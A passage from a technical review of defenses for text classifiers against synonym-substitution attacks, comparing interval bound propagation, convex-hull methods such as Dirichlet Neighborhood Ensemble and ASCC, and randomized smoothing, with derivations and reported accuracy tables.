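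Jia and colleagues started with boxes of zero size and enlarged them gradually during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on development data by about 5 points for the CNN and 19 for the LSTM. They also passed each GloVe vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training could arrange the substitutes to fit a box well. When they removed this layer or drew the box before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data, compared with 72.5% for the full method. Training with IBP made the boxes narrower than those around the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, while ordinary training did so for 54.5%.

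Huang and colleagues also got better certificates by moving synonyms closer together. They replaced GloVe with counter-fitted vectors as the classifier's embeddings, which increased the share of examples that IBP could verify by up to 33.2% but slightly lowered clean accuracy. DNE and ASCC use counter-fitted vectors only to choose the substitutes, so their hulls don't automatically shrink.

Tight bounds restrict what a network can learn. Mao and colleagues show that for two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all contributions from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If the combined matrix is 100 by 100 and has no zero weights, only 199 of its 10,000 signs can be chosen freely. This restriction may help explain why the clean accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89% to 81%. The CNN was only 86% accurate even on the clean training reviews, so it was underfitting.

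Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, still describe IBP's estimates as conservative and computationally demanding. Their alternative limits how fast the output F can change, using upper bounds M on its first derivatives and T on its second derivatives. A change d to the input then satisfies

$$|F(x+d)-F(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_j|d_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|d_j||d_k|$$

Training penalizes large values of M and T. On a Yahoo dataset, Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7%, about 23 points higher than with first derivatives alone. They derive the bounds for CNNs and LSTMs, so the method does not provide a certificate for BERT.

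### Errors at the corners and errors in between

For the first layer, the limits can easily be calculated from the hull itself instead of a box, because a linear function reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners. Huang and colleagues run each corner of their sentence-level hull through this layer and take the lowest and highest results. In the example, this puts the score 3 − v₁ − v₂ between 1 and 3, which is enough for a certificate. But a ReLU bends the region, so it may no longer be the hull of the transformed corners, and Huang and colleagues also use boxes from that point on. DNE and ASCC avoid this problem by training on individual points in the hull instead of computing limits.

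How well these points represent real substitutions depends on the loss. If the loss L is convex in the embedding, its value at a weighted average is never higher than the weighted average of its values at the words:

$$L\Big(\sum_s w_s v(s)\Big)\;\le\;\sum_s w_s L(v(s))\;\le\;\max_s L(v(s))$$

When the loss is convex, its maximum over the hull equals its maximum over the words, so replacing the words with their hull does not raise the worst-case loss. The same holds for a whole text, even if the loss is convex only in each word's embedding separately. Starting from any point in the region, one can replace the embedding at each position in turn with that of an allowed word, without lowering the loss, until the result is a real text.

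A classifier that averages the embeddings and applies one linear layer meets this condition with the usual cross-entropy loss, but the models in these experiments generally don't. Even Jia and colleagues' bag-of-words model for IMDB passes the average through a two-layer network. LSTMs and attention layers multiply activations together, as in the score 1 − 2v₁v₂, so their losses can peak at points between the word embeddings.

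Zhou and colleagues assume that any point in the convex hull preserves the meaning of the text. For a point between words, this amounts to deciding to give it the same label as the text. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of several words probably doesn't correspond to a real substitution, and their method, ASCC, uses an entropy penalty to push its search toward single words.

If a classifier is correct throughout the hull, it is correct for every listed substitution. Errors at points between words do not make the defense unsafe, because no attacker can create those inputs, but training to prevent them may use up some of the network's capacity and reduce clean accuracy.

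A missed error at a corner is more serious, since it corresponds to a text that an attacker can submit. Convexity does not prevent this. Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate v, with the original word at 0 and its substitutes at −1 and 3, and the score is

$$1+0.5v-1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$$

The words at −1, 0 and 3 score 0.5, 1 and −1, so replacing the original word, at 0, with the word at 3 causes a misclassification. The cross-entropy loss is convex here and is highest at the word at 3. But a gradient search that starts at the original word moves left, because the score falls in that direction, and stops at −1, where the label is still correct. To find the error, it would have to move right, where the score rises to 1.5 before it falls.

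Starting the search from several points makes such misses less likely but does not rule them out. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a gradient search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no permitted change that made a network misclassify an image of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a two.

Huang and colleagues measured the same problem in text. They used short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and allowed up to three edits, few enough that they could check every permitted version of a sentence. For adversarial training they used HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters or words to replace.

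| Permitted edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy over all permitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Typing errors | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

HotFlip missed most of the adversarially trained model's weaknesses to typing errors but few of its weaknesses to synonyms. One likely reason is that a sentence had up to 1.4 million versions with typing errors but at most 5,136 with synonyms. IMDB reviews have far more versions than either, so the result for synonyms may not carry over to them. The model was also trained on real edits rather than on points in a hull. Still, the experiment shows that a model can have high accuracy under the attack used in training and many undiscovered errors. Training on the hull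 provides no certificate that rules out such errors.

### Whether the hull is the best region

Dong and colleagues call the convex hull a "theoretical optimum". They want the smallest region that contains every substitute and is continuous and convex so that a gradient search works well. The hull satisfies this by definition, since any convex region that contains the substitutes must also contain all their weighted averages.

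The claim therefore depends on requiring the region to be convex. In the two-dimensional example, the two straight lines from the original word to its substitutes also form a continuous region containing all three words. This region is smaller than the triangle and excludes the misleading point (1,1), and the score 1 − 2v₁v₂ equals 1 along both lines. It isn't convex, but a search could follow each line separately. The set of three words is smaller still and contains no false errors, but a gradient search can't move between separate points.

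Dong and colleagues also compared the sizes of the three regions and found that, on average, the hull's area was 29.2% of the box's and 8.4% of the ball's. They calculated these areas after projecting GloVe vectors onto two dimensions, but the classifiers use all 300. The ball in this comparison was the smallest that contained all the substitutes, whereas the ball in their robustness experiment had a fixed radius and may have contained none. The 8.4% figure therefore cannot explain the fixed-radius ball's poor results.

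Nine points span at most eight dimensions, so their hull has zero volume in the full 300-dimensional space. The ratio of the hull's volume to the box's would therefore be 0% for practically every word, however far apart its substitutes were. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (2024), which compares the hull volumes of texts before and after rephrasing, first reduces the embeddings to eight dimensions for this reason. The ratio also depends strongly on the number of dimensions. If each substitute differs from the original word along its own axis, the hull fills half of the box in two dimensions, a sixth in three and 1/40,320 in eight.

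The regions can also be compared by how much a score can vary within each. Suppose the score is linear with weights a, and let d be the difference between the embeddings of a word and its only substitute. The score varies by |Σaⱼdⱼ| across the hull, where positive and negative terms can cancel, and by Σ|aⱼdⱼ| across the box, where they cannot. If a and d each consist of 300 independent, normally distributed numbers, the average variation is about 14 times as large for the box as for the hull. Real weights aren't random, and training with IBP would reduce the gap between the two regions, but this comparison still supports the hull better than the areas do because it concerns the classifier's output.

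Another reason to avoid the box, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that it may contain irrelevant words. This is probably rare at the input layer. Even if a tenth word came from the same distribution as the nine in the set, each of its coordinates would have only an 80% chance of falling within their range. If the coordinates were independent, the chance of all 300 falling within range would be about 10⁻²⁹. Both the extra space in the box and the interior of the hull consist almost entirely of points that are not words.

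The smallest region is the right choice only if the substitution set contains every word an attacker might use. Otherwise a larger region may protect better, and DNE deliberately trains on a larger hull than the set requires.

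## Training on random points in the hull: Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

DNE trains a classifier on points inside the hull, which it draws at random and then moves toward higher loss. Zhou and colleagues described the method in a 2020 preprint. *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), a revised version presented at the ACL conference, has the same algorithm but different settings and results.

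For each training text, DNE works as follows:

1. For every word, draw random weights for the word, its substitutes and its two-hop neighbors (the substitutes of its substitutes).
2. Use the weights to mix their embeddings into a single point, and put this point in place of the word.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient three times, each time making the correct label less probable.
4. Train the classifier to give the correct label at every point that this search visited.

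At test time, DNE draws 16 random versions of the input, without the search, and averages the classifier's predictions.

### Drawing a random point

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For a word whose set contains s₁ to sₙ, the random point is

$$\nu=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,v(s_j),\qquad (\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n)\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n)$$

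If all the parameters have the same value α, each word's weight averages 1/n, whatever α is. The value of α controls how evenly a single draw divides the weight. The sum of the squared weights measures this, since it is 1 when one word has all the weight and 1/n when all n words have equal weight. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\beta_j^2\Big]=n\cdot\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{n\alpha\,(n\alpha+1)}=\frac{\alpha+1}{n\alpha+1}$$

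For a full substitution set of nine words, this gives:

| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Draws in which one word has over half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Very large | 0.11 | 0% |

With α = 0.1, most points lie fairly close to a single word, so training resembles real substitution. With α = 1, a typical point's weights are about as spread out as those of an equal blend of five words.

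The published settings list no separate α for the original word, so it apparently has the same expected weight as each of its substitutes. At α = 0.1, the original word would dominate 9% of draws, and one of the substitutes would dominate 72%. DNE classifies random blends of a review's words and their synonyms even when nobody has tampered with the review.

### Why training uses two-hop neighbors

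The attacker may replace a word only with one of its substitutes, a single hop. But the classifier receives only the altered text, so at test time DNE samples around the new word. If the attacker has replaced "dull" with "dreary", the mixture may include "gloomy", which is on the list for "dreary" but perhaps not for "dull".

Suppose that "dull", "dreary" and "gloomy" lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and that each can replace only the words next to it. The hull of "dull" runs from 0 to 1, and the hull of "dreary" from 0 to 2. With α = 1, half of the points that DNE draws around "dreary" lie beyond 1. A classifier trained only on the hull of "dull" would never have seen those points labeled as part of the original review.

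DNE trains on points in the convex hull of a word, its substitutes and its two-hop neighbors (the substitutes' own substitutes). This region contains the hull around every word that an attacker may swap in, so it also contains every point that DNE can draw after an attack.

The larger hull also includes more words with the wrong meaning. For example, the hull of "fine" may include "weak" by way of "thin". Zhou and colleagues limit this by giving each two-hop neighbor an expected weight λ times that of a word in the substitution set. Expected weights in a Dirichlet distribution are proportional to its parameters, so a two-hop neighbor has the parameter λα.

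On IMDB, the preprint used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The ACL version gives values of 1 for the substitution set and 0.5 for two-hop neighbors, equivalent to α = 1 and λ = 0.5. This difference has a large effect because a word can have many two-hop neighbors. Eight substitutes with eight neighbors each could give up to 64, though the lists usually overlap. With 30 two-hop neighbors, their combined weight averages 25% under the preprint's settings and 62.5% under the ACL version's. In this example, the expected sum of squared weights is 0.49 for the preprint and 0.07 for the ACL version, so a typical training point in the ACL version is about as spread out as an equal blend of 15 words.

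### Searching for a harmful mixture

The search updates the logarithms of the weights, η = log β. After each step, a softmax exponentiates these values and divides each result by their total, so the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The point therefore stays inside the hull, however large the step.

The preprint prints the update as

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\epsilon\left\|\frac{\partial\log p(\tilde{x},y)}{\partial\eta}\right\|_2$$

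where p is the probability of the correct label y for the mixed text x̃ and ε is the step size. Taken literally, this formula does nothing. The norm is a single number, so the update lowers every log-weight by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. The ACL version prints the same formula. Zhou and colleagues presumably meant a normalized gradient:

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\frac{\partial\log p(\tilde{x},y)}{\partial\eta}$$

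The effect of DNE's step size of 10 also depends on whether the gradient is normalized for each word separately or for the whole text at once. If it is normalized separately, one step for a word with a single alternative would multiply the ratio between the two weights by about 1.4 million. The search would then land almost exactly on a real word, and α would matter much less. If it is normalized for the whole text and 108 replaceable words share the step equally, the ratio would change by a factor of only about four. The paper describes the steps as small, which fits whole-text normalization better.

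The gradient for each log-weight is

$$g_j=\beta_j\,\big(v(s_j)-\nu\big)\cdot\nabla_{\nu}\log p$$

Because of the factor βⱼ, a word with almost no weight has almost no influence on the direction of the search, even if it would be the most harmful substitute. The result of the search therefore depends strongly on the initial random draw.

Random starting points can still help the search avoid dead ends. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with words at −1, 0 and 3, a search that began at the original word moved left and missed the misclassified word at 3. A search that begins anywhere beyond 1 moves right. With α = 1, a third of random draws start there. If training passes over the data 20 times, the maximum in these experiments, and draws new weights on each pass, the chance of never starting there is about 0.03%. But in a real text, the harmful combination may involve many words, and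 a few random draws are much less likely to start near it.

Under the min-max formula, the classifier would train only on the worst point, but DNE trains it on every point the search generates, to cover more of the hull. It uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss at each point. Zhou and colleagues derive this loss from the goal of classifying as large a share of random points as possible correctly. They replace the yes-or-no outcome at each point with the probability of the correct label, and then replace the logarithm of the average probability with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. If the probabilities at two points are 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of their average is −0.69, but the average of their logarithms is −1.20. The loss therefore gives extra weight to points where the classifier does badly.

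### Moving the embeddings together

DNE also trains the word embeddings. Since each point is a weighted average, the gradient of the loss with respect to a word's embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v(s_j)}=\beta_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu}$$

A training step thus moves all the embeddings in the mixture in the same direction, each in proportion to its weight. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with ordinary adversarial training, which updates the embedding of one synonym at a time. Those separate updates make the synonyms drift relative to each other, and the classifier may fail on a word whose embedding has moved since it learned to handle that word.

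They suggest this drift is probably why Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues kept their word vectors fixed. Fixed vectors avoid the drift but cannot adapt to the task, although Jia and colleagues' trainable layer partly makes up for this. Joint updates move synonyms in the same direction, which does not by itself bring them closer together, so they work differently from the training that narrowed Jia and colleagues' boxes.

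### Averaging predictions at test time

To classify a text, DNE draws 16 random points for each word from the hull of its substitution set, without two-hop neighbors. This produces 16 versions of the text. The network classifies each one, so a prediction costs 16 times as much as usual. DNE then averages the probabilities, giving each version the weight

$$w=\sum_{c\neq y^*}\big(p_{y^*}-p_c\big)^3$$

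where y* is the most probable label for that version and the sum runs over the other labels. With two labels, a prediction at 95% confidence has a weight of 0.729 and one at 60% has a weight of 0.008. If one version is 95% negative and the other 15 are 60% positive, the weighted average is 87% negative. A single confident prediction can therefore overrule all the others, which helps if confident predictions are usually right but gives an attacker an opening if they aren't.

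### Results on reviews and news

Both versions of the paper test 1,000 random examples per dataset, mostly with matched synonyms. The results below are for an LSTM on IMDB, and the first five rows come from the preprint.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic with filter | Genetic without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
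| Interval training (IBP) | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| Random synonym replacement | 89.7% | 37.7% | 40.5% | 8.1% |
| DNE, preprint | 88.2% | 82.3% | 80.5% | 77.2% |
| DNE, ACL version | 87.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 82.8% |

The last column is the hardest test because the attack has more substitutes to choose from without the language-model filter. In the preprint, DNE lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy and was 12.9 points more accurate than IBP under this attack. With 1,000 examples, the margin of error on 77.2% is about 2.6 points, much less than the gap between DNE and IBP.

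DNE's advantage over training on adversarial examples is largest on the LSTM. In the preprint, under the unfiltered Genetic attack, both defenses scored 77.2% on the bag-of-words model, and DNE led by 76.5% to 72.0% on the CNN. The broader mixtures in the ACL version raised DNE's accuracy under this attack on all three models but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points on the bag-of-words model and 3.5 on the CNN.

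Random synonym replacement is an important comparison because it also randomizes the input and averages predictions, but uses real words instead of mixtures. Its reported results changed considerably between the two versions of the paper. For the LSTM, the ACL version's table changes the result under PWWS from 37.7% to 71.5%, and under unfiltered Genetic from 8.1% to 35.5%, although the text still gives 8.1%. The size of DNE's advantage over this baseline therefore depends on the version, but it is large under the Genetic attack in both.

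On AG News, the preprint's LSTM with DNE was 91.9% accurate on clean articles and 89.5% accurate under the unfiltered Genetic attack. Under the same attack, accuracy was 78.8% with training on adversarial examples and 77.9% with IBP.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues also trained CNNs and LSTMs with their usual synonym lists but attacked them with TextFooler, using its own lists. On AG News, DNE's average accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of training on adversarial examples, and on IMDB it was 13.4% higher.

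### Results on sentence pairs

DNE also works with BERT, for which IBP had no usable results. The preprint reports these accuracies on SNLI:

| Training of BERT | Clean | PWWS | Genetic with filter | Genetic without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 42.6% | 56.7% | 19.9% |
| Adversarial examples | 89.4% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
| Random synonym replacement | 89.9% | 72.7% | 42.7% | 27.0% |
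| DNE | 89.3% | 71.7% | 80.0% | 61.6% |

Random replacement did one point better than DNE under PWWS, but on 1,000 examples that difference could easily be chance. Under unfiltered Genetic, it did 34.6 points worse than DNE. Training on random replacements may be enough against the greedy search of PWWS but still leave many harmful combinations for the more thorough Genetic attack to find.

DNE led adversarial examples by only 3.4 points, or by 4.5 using the 62.7% reported in the ACL version. On the bag-of-words model for SNLI, DNE and IBP nearly tied, at 71.5% and 71.0%. DNE's advantages are thus much smaller on short hypotheses than on long reviews, perhaps because short texts have fewer combinations of substitutions for the other methods to miss.

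### What each part of the method contributes

Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of DNE one at a time from a CNN and tested it on the IMDB validation set. The last two columns are for the Genetic attack without the filter.

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% | |
| Without two-hop neighbors | 86.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% | −45.0 |
| Without the gradient search | 87.8% | 73.6% | 40.8% | −34.6 |
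| Without joint embedding updates | 86.2% | 77.2% | 62.6% | −12.8 |
| Without averaging | 85.8% | 79.6% | 66.0% | −9.4 |

With neither two-hop neighbors nor the search, the model scored only 17.0% under Genetic. Adding the search alone raises accuracy by 13.4 points, adding two-hop neighbors alone by 23.8, and adding both by 58.4. The two parts evidently depend on each other. The larger hull contains the right region to search, but random sampling alone misses many of the harmful points there.

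The 17.0% accuracy also shows that drawing random points from the plain synonym hull is a weak defense, even with joint updates and averaging. Adding the search helps, but accuracy is still poor at 30.4%. Part of this failure comes from DNE's design. When DNE trains without two-hop neighbors, it still samples around the substituted word at test time, so it classifies points outside its training region. A classifier that reads the substituted word's embedding directly would stay inside the plain hull. Dong and colleagues' ASCC does this, and it was 79.0% accurate with an LSTM under the filtered Genetic attack. The ablation therefore shows that the plain hull is too small for a classifier that randomizes its input at test time, but it doesn't show whether the hull is too small in general.

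Without averaging, each prediction uses a single random draw. This makes the classifier less accurate and gives the attacker more chances to succeed by luck. The Genetic attack makes thousands of queries, each with a new draw, and may stop at a wrong prediction that a second draw would not repeat. Some of the 9.4 points may come from such one-off errors rather than from texts that the classifier consistently gets wrong.

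Zhou and colleagues also tested whether mixing matters by starting from a random word among the two-hop neighbors instead of a mixture, then applying the same adversarial training. Accuracy was 85.0% on clean reviews, 75.8% under PWWS and 54.6% under Genetic, which is 20.8 points below full DNE. This supports training inside the hull, but the comparison may not isolate the effect of mixing. A single word is a corner of the hull, where one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so every component gⱼ of the gradient is zero and the search cannot move. Unless the implementation started slightly inside the hull, this version removed the search as well as the mixtures.

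### How broad the mixtures should be

The experiments that vary α and λ, also on IMDB, show a trade-off. In the last row, two-hop neighbors have the same weight as the substitution set.

| α | λ | Clean | PWWS | Genetic without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 86.2% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 85.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
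| 1 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 81.6% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 82.4% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a larger α generally makes models more robust but less accurate on clean data. This holds under the Genetic attack, but under PWWS the larger α gives slightly lower accuracy at each value of λ. Broad mixtures narrow the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, in one case to 3.4 points, but this helps a defender little if clean accuracy falls just as much.

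They also attribute the lower clean accuracy in the last row to treating two-hop neighbors equally. But with α = 1, clean accuracy was even lower when λ was 0.5, so the broad mixture may cause most of the loss.

The full model in the ablation has exactly the same scores as the row with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1. The ACL version reports using α = 1 and λ = 0.5 in its experiments, but it reprints these ablation results from the preprint. The ablation therefore probably reflects the older settings, and each part may contribute differently in the models behind the ACL version's main results.

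### What a certificate would need

The preprint calls DNE a "randomized smoothing method", while the ACL abstract calls it "a randomized method". Randomized smoothing usually comes with a proof of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image and prove that no change below a certain length can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. Their proof does not directly apply to synonyms, which may be far apart in embedding space.

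*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) developed a version for word substitution. Its classifier replaces each word with a random member of the word's perturbation set, a larger set of related words, and predicts the label that comes up most often. An attacker's substitution changes which random texts the classifier may receive, but if the old and new perturbation sets overlap heavily, the probability of each label cannot change much.

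For each word i, let oᵢ be the smallest share of its perturbation set that any of its synonyms also has in theirs. If the attacker may change every word, no label's probability can change by more than

$$D=1-\prod_i o_i$$

The attacker can lower the correct label's probability by at most D and raise any other label's by at most D, so the prediction is safe if the correct label leads every other label by more than 2D.

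With three replaceable words and an overlap of 95% each, D is 0.14, so the lead must exceed 29 percentage points. With ten such words, it must exceed 80 points, and with 14, no lead is large enough. A long review therefore needs nearly complete overlap. Ye and colleagues achieve this by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects at most 100 words, they all get the same perturbation set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the probabilities. For longer chains, each word's set contains the 100 words in the chain most similar to it.

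This method certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews with BERT and 81.2% with a CNN, whose clean accuracy was 88.1%. Limiting the sets to 20 words made them overlap less, which reduced the CNN's certified accuracy to 65.6%. Allowing 1,000 words reduced even clean accuracy to 67.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues' CNN achieved, because the synonym lists differ.

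DNE has no such overlap. The hulls of two synonyms involve at most 17 different words, and if their 300-dimensional vectors are in general position, each mixture comes from only one set of weights. The two hulls therefore meet only where all the weight is on shared words. If each hull has a word that the other lacks, a Dirichlet draw has zero probability of landing where they meet, so the overlap is zero, D is 1, and Ye and colleagues' condition can never hold. Two-hop neighbors do not change this, because they enlarge the region used in training but not the one DNE samples from at test time.

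A certificate of this kind also needs a reliable estimate of how often each label comes up. If all 16 of DNE's draws gave the same label, one could conclude with 99% confidence only that the label's true share was above 75%. If all of the 5,000 draws that Zhou and colleagues cite for SAFER gave the same label, one could conclude that its share was above 99.9%. DNE's confidence weights are another obstacle, because they can let one confident draw outweigh the other 15, while the proof is about how often each label comes up.

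Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that DNE gives no certified lower bounds. They still write that training on the worst points can guarantee robustness throughout the hull "with high probability". However, they do not derive that probability, and three gradient steps from a random start may not reach the worst point.

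## Training against the worst point in the hull: Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination

DNE's searches depend partly on chance, because each starts from a random mixture and takes only three steps. ASCC instead runs a single, more intensive search for the most damaging point in the hull of each training text, using a penalty that steers the search toward real words. It then trains the classifier on both that point and the original text. At test time, the classifier uses the embeddings of the unmodified text, without sampling or averaging, so a prediction takes no more computation than usual.

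### Weights that cannot leave the hull

Like DNE, ASCC uses a softmax to keep its search inside the hull. Dong and colleagues search over unrestricted numbers z and turn them into weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}},\qquad \hat v_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij})$$

Here sᵢⱼ is the j-th member of the substitution set for word i, and v̂ᵢ is the point that replaces the word's embedding. Raising zᵢⱼ moves v̂ᵢ toward the embedding of sᵢⱼ. No word can receive all of the weight, but in a set of nine words, one whose z exceeds each of the others by 10 receives 99.96% of it.

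The search updates the z values with Adam, an optimizer that divides each variable's step by the size of its recent gradients. It takes ten steps with a learning rate of 10 and leaves the network unchanged. This learning rate is very large for a softmax. With Adam's usual settings, the first step moves every z up or down by about 10, even if its gradient is small. If one word's z moves up and another's moves down, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. After one step, the mixture therefore consists almost entirely of the words toward which the loss was rising.

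DNE's search is much weaker if, as its description suggests, it normalizes the gradient over the whole text. Adam also fixes a weakness in DNE, where a substitute with little weight has a small gradient and so hardly affects the search direction. Adam's first step moves such a substitute as far as any other word.

The disadvantage is that the gradient at the starting point largely determines the result, and later steps can hardly reverse it. Once a word has lost nearly all its weight, the gradient that could restore it is almost zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the words lie at −1, 0 and 3, and only the word at 3 causes an error. If the search starts with equal weights, the mixture lies at 2/3, where the loss rises to the left. The first step raises the weights of the words at −1 and 0 and eliminates the word at 3, so the search misses the error.

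### Penalizing mixtures

Without a further restriction, the search may stop at a blend of several words that no attacker can submit. Dong and colleagues measure how mixed a point is by the entropy of its weights:

$$H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and highest when every word has the same weight. For nine words, the maximum is log 9, or 2.20. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, the usual way to encourage sparsity, would have no effect here because that sum is always one.

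For a text of m words, the search tries to solve

$$\max_z\left[-\log p(y\mid \hat v(x))\;-\;\frac{10}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(w_i)\right]$$

The first term is the classification loss at the mixed text v̂(x), and the second is the average entropy multiplied by a weight of 10.

The earlier example with a word at (0,0), substitutes at (2,0) and (0,2) and a score of 1 − 2v₁v₂ shows what the penalty does. With the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, a one-word text gives these values:

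| Point | Score | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus 10 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three words | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.313 |
| Midpoint of the substitutes | −1 | 1.313 | 0.693 | −5.618 |

Without the penalty, the midpoint would be the worse point for the classifier, and training would target an error that cannot occur. With the penalty, a real word scores higher in the search. A word and the midpoint have equal value at an entropy weight of 1.44, but a search that takes small steps could still get stuck at the midpoint, which remains a local maximum along the line between the two substitutes until the weight passes 2.92. Above that, any small push away from the midpoint sends the search toward one of the words.

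The penalty favors whichever word is already ahead. Its contribution to the gradient for zᵢⱼ is

$$\frac{10}{m}\,w_{ij}\big(\log w_{ij}+H(w_i)\big)$$

This is zero when all the words have equal weight, so the loss alone determines the first direction from that starting point. Once some words have more weight than others, the penalty increases the difference.

The entropy penalty can also trap the search at a harmless word. Entropy rises extremely steeply near a corner of the hull, so every word is a local maximum of the penalized objective, including words that the classifier handles easily. In a one-word text, moving just 1% of the weight from one word to another adds a penalty of 0.56. The move improves the objective only if it raises the loss by more than that.

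In longer texts, averaging weakens both effects for each word. The entropy weight per word is 1.25 in an eight-word SNLI hypothesis and 0.047 in a 215-word review. If the losses in the table stayed the same and only one word could change, the midpoint would score highest in any text of seven words or more. A single word usually affects the loss less in a long text, which partly offsets the weaker penalty, but the penalty still does not ensure that every point in a long review lies close to a real word.

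### Training on the result

After the search, the classifier trains on the original text and the mixed text together. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log p(y\mid v(x))+4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid v(x))\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat v(x))\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction for the mixed text departs from the prediction for the original:

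$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% on the original and 60% on the mixture, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. Multiplied by 4, the divergence contributes 0.905, so most of the total loss comes from the disagreement between the two predictions. The KL term does not depend on the label, so a classifier that gave every input the same probabilities would make it zero. Only the ordinary loss discourages this.

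One round of training proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of texts and look up the embeddings of their words and substitutes.
2. Hold the network and embeddings fixed, and adjust z for ten steps to find a mixed version of each text.
3. Run the network on the original and mixed versions and compute the objective.
4. Update the network's parameters θ and the word embeddings v by gradient.

The entropy penalty appears only in step 2. Adding it to step 4 would have no effect, because the entropy depends on the mixture weights and not on θ or v. Each training text takes about twelve times as much computation as in ordinary training, because it requires ten search steps and a final update on two versions of the text.

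ASCC trains only on the last point its search visits, while DNE trains on every point, so ASCC depends more on where the search ends. ASCC also trains on the unmodified text, which DNE does only to the extent that a random mixture resembles it.

### Results and the effect of the penalty

An LSTM trained with ASCC on IMDB was 77.1% accurate under the PWWS attack, close to its 79.0% under the filtered Genetic attack. Its clean accuracy fell by six points to 82.5%, which means about 50% more errors on ordinary reviews. Dong and colleagues report that ASCC was more accurate under attack than the earlier defenses they tested on both IMDB and SNLI.

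The results on SNLI are probably closer to the models' true robustness than those on IMDB. A later paper on fine-tuning, discussed below, puts the average number of permitted combinations for an SNLI input at 6.5⁴, or about 1,800. The Genetic attack in that paper uses a population of 60 for up to 40 generations, so it can examine up to 2,400 candidates. It may repeat some, but it has enough queries to cover much of the space for a typical hypothesis, which is impossible for a long review.

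Dong and colleagues also varied the entropy weight for a CNN on IMDB. They call 10 the best value, but accuracy under PWWS was still higher at 15. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalizing mixtures than for any particular weight. The best value may depend on the attack, as the best breadth of mixtures did for DNE. A weight chosen for one CNN on long reviews may also suit short texts poorly, where averaging makes the penalty per word much stronger.

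### Reusable word vectors

ASCC trains the embeddings along with the network, and much of the resulting robustness is in the embeddings. Dong and colleagues took the word vectors from a model trained with ASCC and used them in an LSTM that they trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial search. This LSTM was 73.4% accurate under attack, within six points of the fully defended model.

The KL term gives a plausible explanation. The easiest way to make a classifier's predictions agree across a hull is often to make the hull small in the directions that affect the prediction. If two synonyms then have nearly the same embedding, an ordinary network will usually treat them alike. In terms of a bound, a network f whose output changes by at most K per unit of distance satisfies

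$$|f(v(a))-f(v(b))|\;\le\;K\,\|v(a)-v(b)\|$$

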